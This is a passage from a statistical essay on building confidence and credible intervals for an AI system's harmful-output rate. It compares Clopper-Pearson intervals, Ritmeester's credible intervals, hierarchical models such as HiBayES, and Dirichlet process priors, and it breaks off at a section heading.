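The upper limits from the uniform prior and from Clopper-Pearson are almost the same, at 5.02% and 5.04%. The formulas show why. For two-sided 95% intervals, the limits are these quantiles:

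| Limit | Clopper-Pearson | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Lower (2.5% quantile) | Beta(k, n − k + 1) | Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) |
| Upper (97.5% quantile) | Beta(k + 1, n − k) | Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) |

At the upper limit, the distributions differ by one harmless output, which has little effect when there are already 196. The lower limit differs more, at 0.81% under the uniform prior and 0.55% by Clopper-Pearson, because the distributions there differ by one harmful output and there are only 4. The uniform-prior interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson one.

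Bowyer and colleagues describe the Clopper-Pearson interval as the Bayesian interval with the uniform prior removed. More specifically, Hofer and Held say that its lower limit is the one a Bayesian would get from a Beta(0, 1) prior, and its upper limit the one from a Beta(1, 0) prior. Both priors are improper, which means their total weight is infinite. Beta(0, 1) concentrates near p = 0 and Beta(1, 0) near p = 1, so each prior pushes its limit outwards.

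The correspondence comes from the identity between binomial and Beta probabilities that also gives the Clopper-Pearson limits. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) sets out this identity. A frequentist uses it to turn binomial probabilities into limits, while a Bayesian can read the same Beta distribution as a posterior.

Some readers have a prior density that never increases with p, meaning they think a higher harmful fraction is no more plausible than a lower one. Compared with a uniform prior, theirs shifts belief towards lower values, both before and after the sample. They should therefore have at least 95% belief that p is below the one-sided uniform-prior limit, and so also below the slightly higher Clopper-Pearson limit. The common habit of treating a confidence limit as a statement of belief does not mislead them in this case. The argument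 does not apply to a regulator who suspects that many applicants have a harmful fraction near 5%, because that regulator's prior rises towards 5%.

### Borrowing from an earlier system

With the Beta(2, 198) prior, the upper limit after 4 harmful outputs falls from 5.0% to 2.9%. The evaluator is in effect pooling two samples of 200, which is reasonable only if the new system behaves much like the old one. Suppose the new system's harmful fraction is 5% and the sample contains 10 harmful outputs, exactly the expected number. The posterior is then Beta(12, 388), and its 95% interval, 1.6% to 4.9%, misses the true value. The uniform prior would have given 2.8% to 9.0%.

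The evaluator can guard against this by giving the old results less weight. If each old output counts as a quarter of a new one, the prior is Beta(0.5, 49.5), and 10 harmful outputs in 200 give an interval of 2.1% to 7.0%. With 4 harmful outputs in 200, the interval is 0.5% to 3.8%, still narrower than the uniform prior's.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in *Don't Pass@k*, where they simulated eight models, each with a fixed chance of success on each of 30 questions. They altered the models slightly to imitate updates, then ranked the updated versions. When there were only a few trials of the new versions, using up to four trials of the old ones as prior data improved the ranking. With 8 or 16 old trials, the prior data helped at first but became a disadvantage as new trials accumulated. Hariri and colleagues leave guidelines on how much prior data to use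 to future work, so an evaluator who chooses a quarter, or any other weight, is relying on judgement.

A newer version number is weak evidence that a model is at least as safe as its predecessor. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested models on a different task, finding flaws in written software requirements. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 20% of the sound requirements and the later GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 26%, although GPT-5.4 also caught more of the real flaws. Harm rates may not follow the same pattern.

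An evaluator can also use old results without putting them into a prior. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use earlier models' answers to predict a new model's performance on each question in a fixed set and to choose which question to ask next. They build these predictions into a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals that remain valid even when the evaluator checks them repeatedly. If the predictions are poor, the intervals narrow more slowly. A poor informed prior is worse because it moves the interval away from the true value.

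### What a reader should believe after seeing a report

All of these calculations use only the number of harmful outputs among the 200. Standard Bayesian practice is to condition on all the data, which here include the text and exact score of every output. Doing so would require a prior on how the system's whole behaviour relates to p.

In *Non-parametric finite-sample credible intervals with one-dimensional priors* (2026), Ritmeester argues that a useful interval doesn't need such a prior. The argument starts from the fact that people who act on an interval often haven't seen the data. Someone who has seen both the data and a 95% Bayesian interval should be 95% sure that the interval contains the true value. A 95% confidence interval generally justifies that belief only for someone who has seen neither the data nor the interval. Ritmeester proposes intervals that justify at least 95% belief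 for someone who has seen the interval but not the data.

The November version calls the general idea a credible proposition. This is a statement about what the reader should believe that is still true once the reader has taken the statement itself into account. An example is "you should be at least 95% sure that p is below 6%". If Q is the reported statement and b is the reader's belief, the requirement for an interval s is

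b(p lies in s, given Q) ≥ 95%.

To produce such a statement, the evaluator first chooses a statistic T, a quantity calculated from the data. In the running example, T is the harmful count. The evaluator then works out what the reader would believe if they learned only the value of T, and reports something true about that belief.

The proof that this works is short. After seeing the statement, the reader may not know T exactly, because several values could have led to the same statement. The reader's belief is then an average over those values:

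b(p, given Q) = sum over t of b(p, given T = t) · b(T = t, given Q).

Suppose the reader has a uniform prior and the evaluator reports "at least 95% sure that p is below 6%" whenever the posterior supports it. With 200 outputs, the posterior supports it for every count of harmful outputs from 0 to 6. Each of those seven posteriors gives at least 95% probability to values below 6%, so any average of them does too, and the reader can accept the statement without knowing which count occurred.

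The same reasoning works for reports of a posterior mean, quantile or density, because averaging posteriors that share the reported value leaves that value unchanged. It fails for a posterior variance reported alone. Under a uniform prior, 4 harmful outputs in 200 and 196 in 200 both give a posterior with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. A reader told only that figure would not know whether p was near 2% or near 98%, so their uncertainty would be far larger than 1.1 points. Reporting the mean as well solves the problem.

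### Why the rest of the prior drops out

A reader presumably has some beliefs, however vague, about the system's other properties. To see why they don't matter here, let F stand for the full distribution of the system's scores. The reader's probability of seeing k harmful outputs, given p, is an average over every F that has this harmful fraction:

b(k, given p) = ∫ P(k, given F) · b(F, given p) dF.

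The count depends on F only through p, so P(k, given F) is the same for all of these distributions and can move outside the integral. What remains inside is b(F, given p), which integrates to 1. Therefore

b(k, given p) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

b(p, given k) ∝ p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k) · b(p).

The only prior left is b(p). Two readers with the same prior on p should have the same belief about p after learning the count, even if they disagree completely about which topics cause harm or how severe the worst outputs are. With a Beta prior, that belief is the Beta posterior already derived, so the credible intervals in the table satisfy Ritmeester's requirement exactly. The argument also holds for any other prior on p.

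Ritmeester states the result for the value of a CDF at any score chosen in advance, and the harmful fraction is 1 minus the CDF's value at the threshold. But the one-dimensional prior covers only one threshold. If the evaluator publishes harmful counts at two thresholds, the reader's belief about either fraction should take both counts into account. This requires a joint prior on the two fractions, which a DKW band does not need.

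Ritmeester also checked the result by simulation. The program drew a complete score distribution from a full prior, generated a sample from it and computed the report. It repeated this many times, kept only the cases with the same report and counted how often the stated interval contained the true value. These frequencies matched the theory. For an auditor, this is like imagining many systems, as varied as the auditor believes real ones to be, and looking only at those with 4 harmful outputs in 200. The interval should contain the true harmful fraction for 95% of them.

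An evaluator who ignored the sample and reported the 95% interval of the reader's prior would meet the credibility requirement, but the report would be useless. Ritmeester therefore also wants the reported belief to be close to the one the reader would have after studying all the data. In a test where 40% of the observations fell below the chosen score, the count-based intervals were narrower than Clopper-Pearson intervals for small samples, because of the prior, and about equally wide for large ones.

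How much information the count leaves out depends on the reader's other beliefs. The full prior in the simulation assumed that scores follow a normal distribution. Someone who believed that could use the exact scores to estimate the harmful fraction more precisely than the count allows. A reader with no firm view about the shape of the distribution would gain much less from the exact scores.

### The average harm score

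Some evaluators report the average harm score instead of the share above a threshold. The average is harder to handle because its sampling behaviour depends on the whole distribution of scores. A system that always scores 4 on a 1-to-10 scale and one that scores 1 two-thirds of the time and 10 the rest both have a mean of 4. But the sample average is always 4 for the first system and varies a lot for the second, so the rest of the prior no longer cancels.

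Ritmeester replaces the unknown distribution with bounds. Rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, and let μ be the true mean and m the sample mean. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for every distribution on this range, limits the chance that m is at least d above μ to

h(d) = exp(−2nd²),

and the same limit applies to the chance that m is at least d below μ.

Bayes' rule, however, needs to know how probable the observed value of m was, and Hoeffding's inequality only covers ranges of values. Ritmeester gets around this by adding random noise. The evaluator draws a number Z uniformly between −δ and δ and reports results based on T = m + Z instead of m. Then T can equal t only if m is within δ of t, and the density of T at t is

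P(m is between t − δ and t + δ, given μ) / (2δ).

The top line is the probability that a value falls in a range, so Hoeffding's inequality can bound it. Let r be the distance between μ and t. If r is less than δ, the top line is at least 1 − h(δ − r) − h(δ + r) and at most 1. If r is δ or more, the top line is at least 0 and at most h(r − δ).

The evaluator can find a belief that is safe to report for an interval s by using the lower bounds inside s and the upper bounds outside it. Let A be the integral of the lower bound times the prior on μ over s, and let B be the integral of the upper bound times the prior over all other values. The reader's belief that μ lies in s is then at least A/(A + B). The evaluator widens s until this minimum reaches 95%, and needs a prior only on μ to do so.

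For 95% intervals and large samples, the best choice of noise is δ = 0.8049/√n. Some of Ritmeester's formulas multiply by √n instead, which is right for the sum of the scores but not for their average. The credible interval then extends 2.0207/√n to either side of T. A confidence interval from Hoeffding's inequality extends 1.3581/√n, so the credible interval is 49% wider. It is 58% wider at the 80% level and 41% wider at the 99% level.

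With 200 outputs on a 1-to-10 scale, the Hoeffding interval is the sample average plus or minus 0.86 points. Ritmeester's interval is T plus or minus 1.29 points, where T can differ from the sample average by up to 0.51 points. If the average is 4.0 and the noise is 0.2, T is 4.2 and Ritmeester's interval runs from 2.9 to 5.5. Ritmeester's interval would require about 443 outputs to be as narrow as the Hoeffding interval from 200.

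Ritmeester's 95% interval compares even less favourably with the one from a full Bayesian analysis. For large samples, it is at best about twice as wide, when scores are as spread out as the scale allows. Harm scores usually cluster at the low end. If their standard deviation is 0.9 points on the 1-to-10 scale, Ritmeester's interval is about ten times as wide.

Frequentists have tighter intervals for averages, some of which adapt to the observed variance. Ritmeester explains that these intervals don't transfer easily to the Bayesian setting because the best recent ones test each possible value of μ with a different statistic. A reader forming a belief has to condition on the same information for every value, because they can't forget what they learned while considering the previous one.

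The noise also makes the report awkward to use. Two evaluators with identical data will publish different intervals, and neither is allowed to publish the plain sample average, because it would give readers more information than T does. Evaluators who accept a harmful-or-not threshold avoid all these problems, because the count of harmful outputs has a known distribution and needs no noise.

### Turning a pass or fail into evidence

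Regulators often receive only a verdict, such as "passed". The November version shows how to interpret one. A Bayes factor is the number by which evidence multiplies a person's odds for one hypothesis against another. If the statistic T records only whether a frequentist test rejected its null hypothesis, the Bayes factor for a rejection is

P(reject, given the alternative) / P(reject, given the null).

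The numerator is the test's power and the denominator is its size, so every frequentist test has a Bayes factor equal to its power divided by its size.

The earlier regulator approves a system only if none of its 200 outputs is harmful. Suppose the null hypothesis is that p is 2% or more, and the alternative is that p is 0.5% or less. The chance of a clean sample is at most 1.76% under the null and at least 36.7% under the alternative. Dividing the lowest power by the highest size shows that a clean sample gives a Bayes factor of at least 20.9 in favor of the alternative, whatever the reader believes about the values of p within each hypothesis. A reader who initially thought the alternative one-ninth as likely as the null should then think it at least 2.3 times as likely. If the two hypotheses cover all the possibilities, the reader's belief in the alternative rises from 10% to at least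 70%.

If the system fails, the odds for the alternative drop to at most 64% of what they were. A failure is much weaker evidence than a pass, because even a system with a harmful fraction of 0.5% fails 63% of the time.

The result depends on the gap between 0.5% and 2%. If the alternative were "p is below 2%", it would include systems at 1.99%, which pass at almost the same rate as systems at 2%. The guaranteed Bayes factor would then drop to 1, which means no evidence. To get a larger factor, the reader would have to say how plausible each value below 2% is, which is again a prior on p.

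Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, had already proposed reporting the ratio of power to size, which they call the rejection ratio. They intended it for planning experiments. They point out that it gives the correct Bayesian answer only if the reader knows nothing except that the test rejected. They recommend a Bayes factor based on the data once the data are available.

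The difference can be large. Suppose that p is either 1% or 5%, and a system passes if at most 4 of its 200 outputs are harmful. A system at 1% passes 94.8% of the time and a system at 5% passes 2.6% of the time, so learning only that a system passed gives a Bayes factor of about 36 in favour of 1%. The factor is only 5.2 if the reader learns that the count was exactly 4, and about 3,800 if it was zero. A reader who began with even odds would be 97% sure of the lower rate after learning only that the system passed, and 84% sure after learning that the count was 4.

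Each belief is correct given what that reader knows. But a developer with 4 harmful outputs would prefer to publish the verdict, and one with none would prefer the count. If developers can choose the format after seeing the result, a bare "passed" suggests that the count was not especially low, so the factor of 36 is too high.

### Evaluators who read the transcripts

The guarantee holds only for readers who have not inspected the data. This excludes many red teamers, because they read the harmful outputs to understand what went wrong.

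Reading the harmful outputs can change what an evaluator should believe about p. Suppose again that p is either 1% or 5%, with even odds. The evaluator also believes that systems at 5% usually have a particular flaw, so that half of their harmful outputs concern weapons, while at 1% only a tenth do. After finding four harmful outputs in 200, the evaluator is 84% sure of the lower rate, which is reasonable until the evaluator reads them. If two of the four concern weapons, the probability of the lower rate falls to 40%. If none does, it rises to 98%.

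Once the count of harmful outputs is known, reading them changes an evaluator's estimate of p only if the evaluator thinks their content bears on p. Most evaluators would think it does. A harmful answer to a crude, direct request is more worrying than one that took an elaborate trick, partly because it suggests that many other prompts would work too. To turn such impressions into a probability, the evaluator needs a belief about how the kind of harm relates to its frequency, as well as a prior on p. Refusing to read the transcripts would be a poor way to avoid this problem, because reading them is how evaluators discover the judge's mistakes.

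The best reply is that the interval is mainly for readers other than the evaluator, such as a company's board or a regulator, who may have to decide about a release after seeing only a short report. The guarantee applies to them. The evaluator can read every transcript and still correctly tell the board what someone who knows only the count should believe. Board members can also use their own priors. Ritmeester notes that the guarantee still holds if readers see how the result depends on the prior and try several. For a harmful fraction, this only requires the report to state n and k.

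This reply is convincing if the evaluator decides the form of the report before looking at the outputs. The proof assumes that the statement depends on the data only through the count. A developer who publishes one sample's count only when it is low doesn't mislead the board about that system, because the board's belief already reflects the count. The board can be misled if the contents of the transcripts influence what the developer publishes. Suppose that, in the weapons example, the developer attaches the four harmful transcripts when at most one concerns weapons and otherwise sends only the count. A board that receives "4 in 200" with no transcripts will be 84% sure of the lower rate if it doesn't know about this practice, but should be only 28% sure if it does.

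## The Bayesian case for modelling the system's whole behaviour

Many Bayesians think evaluators should use any beliefs they have about how harm varies with topic and wording. Their standard is coherence, which requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another as well as individually reasonable. Suppose a red-teamer thinks that a trick that works on weapons questions will often work on fraud questions too. If the trick works on weapons questions, coherence requires the red-teamer to raise their estimate of its success on fraud questions, even before anyone has tested them. A prior on only the harmful fraction p cannot represent this link between topics.

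*The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the ideal behind this view. A consistent Bayesian would have one prior for the entire world, containing everything they know, and would derive the model for each problem from it. Nobody could write such a prior down, but a person's answers to related questions should be as consistent as if they came from one. The post then argues against this ideal. The practical case for the ideal is strongest when an evaluator has only a few outputs from each kind of prompt.

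### Five harm categories with 40 outputs each

Suppose the 200 outputs in the running example consist of 40 from each of five categories. Three of the weapons outputs and one of the fraud outputs are harmful, and the other three categories have no harmful outputs. Each sample alone gives only a loose bound on the harmful share in its category. The one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 18.3% for weapons and 7.2% for each category with no harmful outputs.

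A hierarchical model gives each category its own harmful fraction and treats the five fractions as draws from a common distribution. Let that distribution be Beta(0.02M, 0.98M), which has a mean of 2%. The number M expresses how alike the categories are, and a larger M means that they differ less. For a category with k harmful outputs in 40, the posterior mean is

(0.02M + k) / (M + 40).

The model therefore pulls each category's estimate towards the common mean of 2%, as if the evaluator had seen M extra outputs at that rate. A full model would also estimate the common mean from the data, but fixing it keeps the arithmetic short.

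The evaluator doesn't know M either. Suppose they consider three possibilities equally likely: M = 5 (very different categories), M = 50, and identical categories. For each possibility, they multiply the probabilities of the five counts, then rescale the three products to sum to 1. This gives posterior weights of 20%, 50% and 29%. The last column shows the average of the estimates using these weights.

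| Category | Raw share | M = 5 | M = 50 | Identical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons (3 in 40) | 7.5% | 6.9% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Fraud (1 in 40) | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Each clean category | 0% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

The averages are more believable than the raw shares, because few people would conclude from 40 clean outputs that a category never produces harm. With M = 50, the 95% upper limits are also less than half the Clopper-Pearson figures, at 8.5% for weapons and 3.3% for a clean category.

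However, much of that precision comes from the prior. The data are only 2.5 times as probable under the best-supported value of M as under the worst-supported one, because four harmful outputs provide little evidence about whether categories differ. An evaluator who began with a firm opinion about M would still hold it after seeing the data.

For a sixth category with only five outputs, all harmless, Clopper-Pearson gives an upper limit of 45%, while the hierarchical model with M = 50 gives 5.4%. The second limit is much tighter, but it hardly depends on the category's own data, since it would be 5.9% with no outputs from that category at all. If the category's true rate were 20%, five outputs could not raise the limit enough to include it. Even if all five were harmful, the limit would rise only to 18.5%. A model that estimated M from the data would adapt faster, because five harmful outputs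 out of five would be strong evidence that the categories differ.

### HiBayES

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a hierarchical framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Their simplest model treats the number of correct answers in each domain j as binomial with its own rate p_j. It then places the log-odds of these rates around a common mean:

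ln( p_j / (1 − p_j) ) = d_j, with each d_j drawn from Normal(μ, σ).

Here μ is the common mean and σ measures how much domains differ, so a small σ has the same effect as a large M. Both μ and σ have priors, and a simulation method called Markov chain Monte Carlo draws values from the joint posterior. Larger versions nest subdomains within domains and domains within models.

The researchers tested the framework on capability benchmarks, not on harm. In one test, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. They estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (95% interval 83% to 85%).

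Luettgau and colleagues warn that the conventional standard errors, which are narrower than these intervals, could mislead. But a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. That gives about 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, so with this much data the two approaches agree. They also agreed in a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with OpenAI's GPT-4o, where GPT-4o was better on the same two of the four benchmarks under both approaches.

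The approaches did differ on overall accuracy. The plain average over all items is about 78%, because most items test reasoning, whereas the hierarchical estimate lies midway between the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues regard the plain average as an overestimate, but whether it is one depends on the question being asked. The harmful fraction p refers to a stated source, so an evaluator has to weight categories by how often that source produces them. Equal weights are right only if the source produces each category equally often.

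The most useful finding for small samples came from GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Researchers ran four AI models on it, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. A binomial model with one success rate for a whole group of tasks can't produce that pattern, so the researchers compared it with a beta-binomial model, which draws a separate rate for each task from a Beta distribution. The beta-binomial model scored better on an estimate of how well each would predict new data. Buran and Čadek likewise found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that a beta-binomial model fitted much better on two other benchmarks, one in mathematics and one for agents.

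*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a follow-up that uses the same software, compared hierarchical models with simpler intervals and with two forms of bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate uncertainty. When the amount of agent data changed, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of extra reasoning moved only a quarter as much as those from a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters. This stability is useful when a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. It doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, though, because an estimate that ignored the data would be perfectly stable.

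HiBayES needs different priors for rare harms. In the simplest model, the prior on the common mean puts about 95% of its probability between rates of 10% and 90%, which is sensible for exam scores. After 4 harmful outputs in 200, it would raise the estimate from 2% to about 3%, which at least errs on the side of caution. The prior on σ is more worrying, because it implies that the log-odds of different domains differ by only about 0.1, or the difference between 2.0% and 2.2% at a harm rate of 2%. Thousands of benchmark items outweighed this prior in the coding and reasoning test, but 40 outputs per category are too few to do so, and the model's estimate for weapons would be nearly the same as for the clean categories.

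The paper's rule for declaring two systems equivalent is also unreliable with small samples. Two systems count as equivalent when one system's 95% interval lies inside the other's. Each interval is the narrowest range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. Suppose one system has 4 harmful outputs in 200 and another has none in 20. Under a uniform prior, the second system's interval runs from 0% to 13.3% and contains the first's. The systems would therefore count as equivalent, although the second could be several times safer or several times more harmful.

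### A prior over the whole CDF

A Bayesian can put a prior on the distribution of a system's harm scores instead of describing its behaviour with categories. Hariri and colleagues do this for graded answers, using a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution from two outcomes to any fixed number. On a 1-to-10 harm scale, the prior would represent a belief about the probabilities of the ten scores, which add up to 1.

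The Dirichlet process, which the statistician Thomas Ferguson invented in 1973, extends the idea to every possible CDF. It has two parameters. F0 is a complete distribution of scores that serves as the prior guess, and β is a positive number that says how firmly the believer holds to it. A random CDF F follows DP(F0, β) if, however one divides the score range into pieces A1, …, Am, the probabilities that F gives those pieces follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

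βF0(A1), …, βF0(Am).

The lecture notes *Nonparametric Bayesian Methods* explain how to draw one CDF from this prior by breaking a stick of length 1 into infinitely many pieces. Each piece is a random share of the remaining stick, with the share drawn from Beta(1, β). The length of the piece is the probability placed on a score drawn from F0. When β is small, the first few pieces use up most of the stick, so nearly all the probability falls on a handful of scores.

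After n outputs with empirical CDF Fn, the posterior is another Dirichlet process, DP(F̄, β + n), with

F̄ = (β · F0 + n · Fn) / (β + n).

The prior guess therefore counts as β earlier outputs. To find the belief about harm, divide the scores into two pieces at the threshold t. Write p0 = 1 − F0(t) for the harmful fraction under the prior guess. The Dirichlet distribution for two pieces is a Beta distribution, so

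before the sample, p follows Beta(βp0, β(1 − p0))

after the sample, p follows Beta(βp0 + k, β(1 − p0) + n − k).

This is the one-dimensional update with a = βp0 and b = β(1 − p0). If F0 puts 1% of its probability above the threshold and β is 200, the prior on p is Beta(2, 198), the same prior that the evaluator took from an earlier system. If F0 puts half its probability there and β is 2, the prior is uniform. Someone who uses a Dirichlet process prior sees every exact score but reaches the same belief about p as someone who knows only the count. An output that scores just below the threshold therefore has the same effect on that belief as one that scores 1.

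The infinite-dimensional prior adds a joint belief about all thresholds, but a single β then has to express the believer's confidence at every threshold. A small β gives the prior guess little weight but implies strong beliefs about rare harms. With p0 = 1% and β = 2, the prior on p is Beta(0.02, 1.98), which puts 77% of its probability on harmful fractions below one in a million. After 200 sampled outputs with none harmful, the 95% upper limit is about 0.02%, compared with 1.5% from Clopper-Pearson.

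### Why the band's worst-case coverage can be zero

Wasserman (2011), in *Frasian Inference*, compares the Dirichlet process with the DKW band. A Bayesian can compute a band that contains the whole CDF with 95% posterior probability. Wasserman states that the worst-case coverage of such a band over all true distributions is, in general, zero.

The cause is easiest to see at the threshold. Suppose that F0 puts one millionth of its probability on harmful scores and β is 10. After 200 clean outputs, the posterior on p is Beta(0.00001, 209.99999), which gives over 99.9% probability to harmful fractions below one in a billion. A band that follows this posterior closely at each score misses the true CDF at the threshold whenever the sample is clean and p is larger than that. Its coverage can be no higher than the chance that at least one output is harmful:

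| True harmful fraction | Chance of a clean sample of 200 | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.4% | 86.6% |
| 0.1% | 81.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.01% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

If F0 assigns no probability to harm, the posterior after a clean sample puts all its probability on p = 0. Coverage then approaches zero as the true p, while still positive, gets smaller. Collecting more outputs does not remove the problem, because for any fixed n, a small enough positive p will probably produce a clean sample.

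A band with the same width at every score, like the DKW band, would not shrink to zero width at the top of the scale, but it can still fail when β is large. With β = 200 and an F0 that rules out harm, a sample of 200 outputs that were all harmful would raise the estimate only to 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. No sample of that size could raise the band enough to include a true fraction of 90%. With β = 1, the prior can shift the estimate by at most half a percentage point, so bands of this kind need not have zero coverage.

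Wasserman notes that letting β shrink to zero recovers the frequentist estimate, the empirical CDF, but adds that this means giving up on Bayes. It also doesn't recover the DKW margin, which provides the frequentist guarantee. With β at zero, the posterior puts all its probability on scores that have already occurred, so a clean sample again gives an upper limit of zero.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Methods* gives an example in which the prior guess is far off. The prior guess is a normal distribution centred on 0, with β = 10, and the 25 observations come from a normal distribution centred on 5. The posterior mean still gives the prior guess a weight of 10/35, so it places about 29% of its probability around 0, where hardly any observation could fall.

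### Was coverage ever the aim?

Wasserman had earlier argued about this comparison that an analyst should use a Bayesian estimate of the CDF only if it has a guarantee like the DKW inequality, and that even then the analyst might as well use the simpler empirical CDF.

A Bayesian can reply that the intervals are meant to be right for 95% of systems drawn from the prior, not to guarantee coverage for every distribution. Someone who holds the prior behind the table expects only about 6 systems in 100,000 to have a harmful fraction above 0.01%. The intervals fail for systems that this person thinks they will almost never meet. The Bayesian would say that judging the intervals by those systems gives an arbitrary list of possibilities as much weight as an informed belief. The dilemma also leaves out the benefits a good prior can have, such as a usable estimate for a category with only five outputs.

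This reply defends an evaluator who actually holds the prior, but not one who chose F0 and β because the formulas were convenient, and few people have a carefully considered opinion about an entire score distribution. Luettgau and colleagues respond to the charge of arbitrariness that a written prior is open to criticism. They recommend prior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates data from the prior and judges whether they look plausible. Such a check would quickly reveal the problem with this Dirichlet process, because almost every simulated sample would contain no harmful outputs, but it can only reveal problems in the features that someone thinks to examine.

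Wasserman also describes ways to use prior opinions without losing coverage. One of them, for testing several hypotheses, divides the error rate unequally according to how plausible each hypothesis seems. The same method works for the five harm categories. If none of the five samples of 40 contains a harmful output and each category gets a fifth of a 5% error rate, every upper limit is 10.9%. An evaluator who cares most about weapons could give that category 4 of the 5 percentage points and divide the rest equally. The limit for weapons then falls to 7.7% and the others rise to 13.9%. All five limits still hold simultaneously at least 95% of the time, whether or not the evaluator's opinion was sensible, provided the evaluator chose the shares before seeing the results.

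### The black-box classifier

*The trouble with Bayes (draft)* gives a different argument against high-dimensional priors. Its example is a hypothetical program that predicts whether lymphoma patients will survive for five years after chemotherapy. Nobody can explain how the program works, but it is right about 990 of 1,000 patients in a representative test sample. Most people would conclude that it is about 99% accurate, however complicated its workings. The post examines whether a coherent Bayesian can reach the same conclusion.

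It begins with two easy answers: a frequentist can be 99% confident that the accuracy is above 83%, and a Bayesian with a uniform prior on the accuracy gets the posterior Beta(991, 11) and a 99% interval from 97.8% to 99.5%. The Bayesian answer looks clearly better.

The Bayesian interval's advantage comes from comparing it with a poorly chosen frequentist bound. The one-sided 99% Clopper-Pearson limit is 98.0%, and the one-sided DKW limit is 94.2%. The 83% figure matches Chebyshev's inequality, a much cruder bound under which an error of ε or more has probability at most 1/(4nε²). Setting this probability to 1% with n = 1,000 gives ε = 15.8 percentage points, and subtracting that from 99% gives 83.2%. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, 97.9% to 99.6%, is almost the same as the Bayesian one.

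The post's main argument, which doesn't depend on that figure, is that a uniform prior on the accuracy is an improvised answer to a single question. The Bayesian couldn't use it to decide what to believe about a second, similar program, or how to revise the estimate given a new theory of cancer. A coherent Bayesian needs a prior over how survival depends on patients' characteristics, and would derive a belief about accuracy from that. The post considers a simpler case, in which 80 of 100 randomly chosen patients survive and the Bayesian wants to estimate the overall survival rate. The prior is uniform over functions that give each kind of patient a survival probability and vary fairly smoothly between similar patients. Under this prior, the estimate stays near 50% almost regardless of the data.

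Suppose, for example, that a source contains 10,000 different prompts, and the believer gives each prompt's harm rate an independent uniform prior. Each prior spreads its weight evenly over all possible rates, but the harmful fraction p is the average of 10,000 independent rates, so its prior has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Now the evaluator samples 200 different prompts and finds 4 harmful outputs. The estimated rate falls to 1/3 for each of the 196 prompts that gave a harmless output and rises to 2/3 for each of the other four. The remaining 9,800 stay at 1/2, so the believer's new estimate of p is 49.7%.

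Very smooth functions avoid this result because every output then carries information about every prompt. But such functions are nearly constant, so using them means assuming that harm hardly varies between prompts. The post also considers a prior with 10% of its probability on smooth functions and the rest on rough ones, and says that this barely helps because one can't tell from the data how smooth the function is.

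That last step is wrong. Under the rough prior, each patient's survival is in effect a fair coin toss, so any particular sequence of 100 outcomes has probability 1/2^100. A sequence with 80 survivors is about 23 million times as probable under a constant function with a uniform prior on its value. Someone who initially gave the smooth functions a 10% probability would therefore become almost certain of them. Their estimate of the overall survival rate would then follow the data, but they would also be convinced, on poor evidence, that survival hardly depends on the patient.

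### A prior on the average and a prior on the rest

The post proposes a better prior, in which the believer first draws the average p from a uniform distribution and then draws functions that vary around it. For harmful outputs, this means letting each prompt's harm rate differ independently from p, by any amount that keeps the average at p. If every output comes from a fresh prompt, the count of harmful outputs is still binomial, so the posterior on p is the same as under a uniform one-dimensional prior.

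This solves the problem for the overall harmful fraction, because beliefs about individual prompts drop out of the calculation, as they do in Ritmeester's argument. The believer can still think that harm varies greatly between prompts.

The same prior gives poor estimates for subsets. Suppose that 20 of the 40 weapons outputs are harmful and none of the other 160 is. The believer's estimate for an untested weapons prompt is 21/202, or about 10%, because the prior assumes that weapons prompts are no more like each other than like other prompts. Clopper-Pearson limits from the weapons outputs alone run from 34% to 66%. A hierarchical model, which adds a separate average for each category, fixes the estimate for weapons but not for prompts written in verse, or for any other subset that the model's designer didn't foresee. The post's final challenge is to find one prior that lets a Bayesian learn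 quickly about every subset, as a frequentist can by counting the harmful outputs in that subset and ignoring the rest.

The frequentist's advantage is smaller than the post suggests. The interval is valid for any one subset chosen in advance, but not for a subset that the evaluator picks because of its results. For example, the evaluator could define a subset that contains only the four prompts that led to harm, and a naive calculation would put its harm rate between 40% and 100%. Even a subset chosen in advance may contain very few outputs, in which case the interval is valid but too wide to be useful. The post also concedes that some subsets are so contrived that even a million observations about them would not be trustworthy.

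In a comment on the post, Richard Kennaway asks why the Bayesian can't also discard the irrelevant outputs and put a simple prior on the rate within the subset. The post's author replies that this leaves no principled place to stop discarding data. If someone were sure that survival followed one of two known formulas, most statisticians would use patients outside the subset to find out which, so ignoring those patients when less is known looks arbitrary. For an evaluator, this argument is strongest when there is good evidence about how categories relate. With little evidence, a full model would narrow the intervals mostly by relying on guesses.

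### Bayes as an ideal

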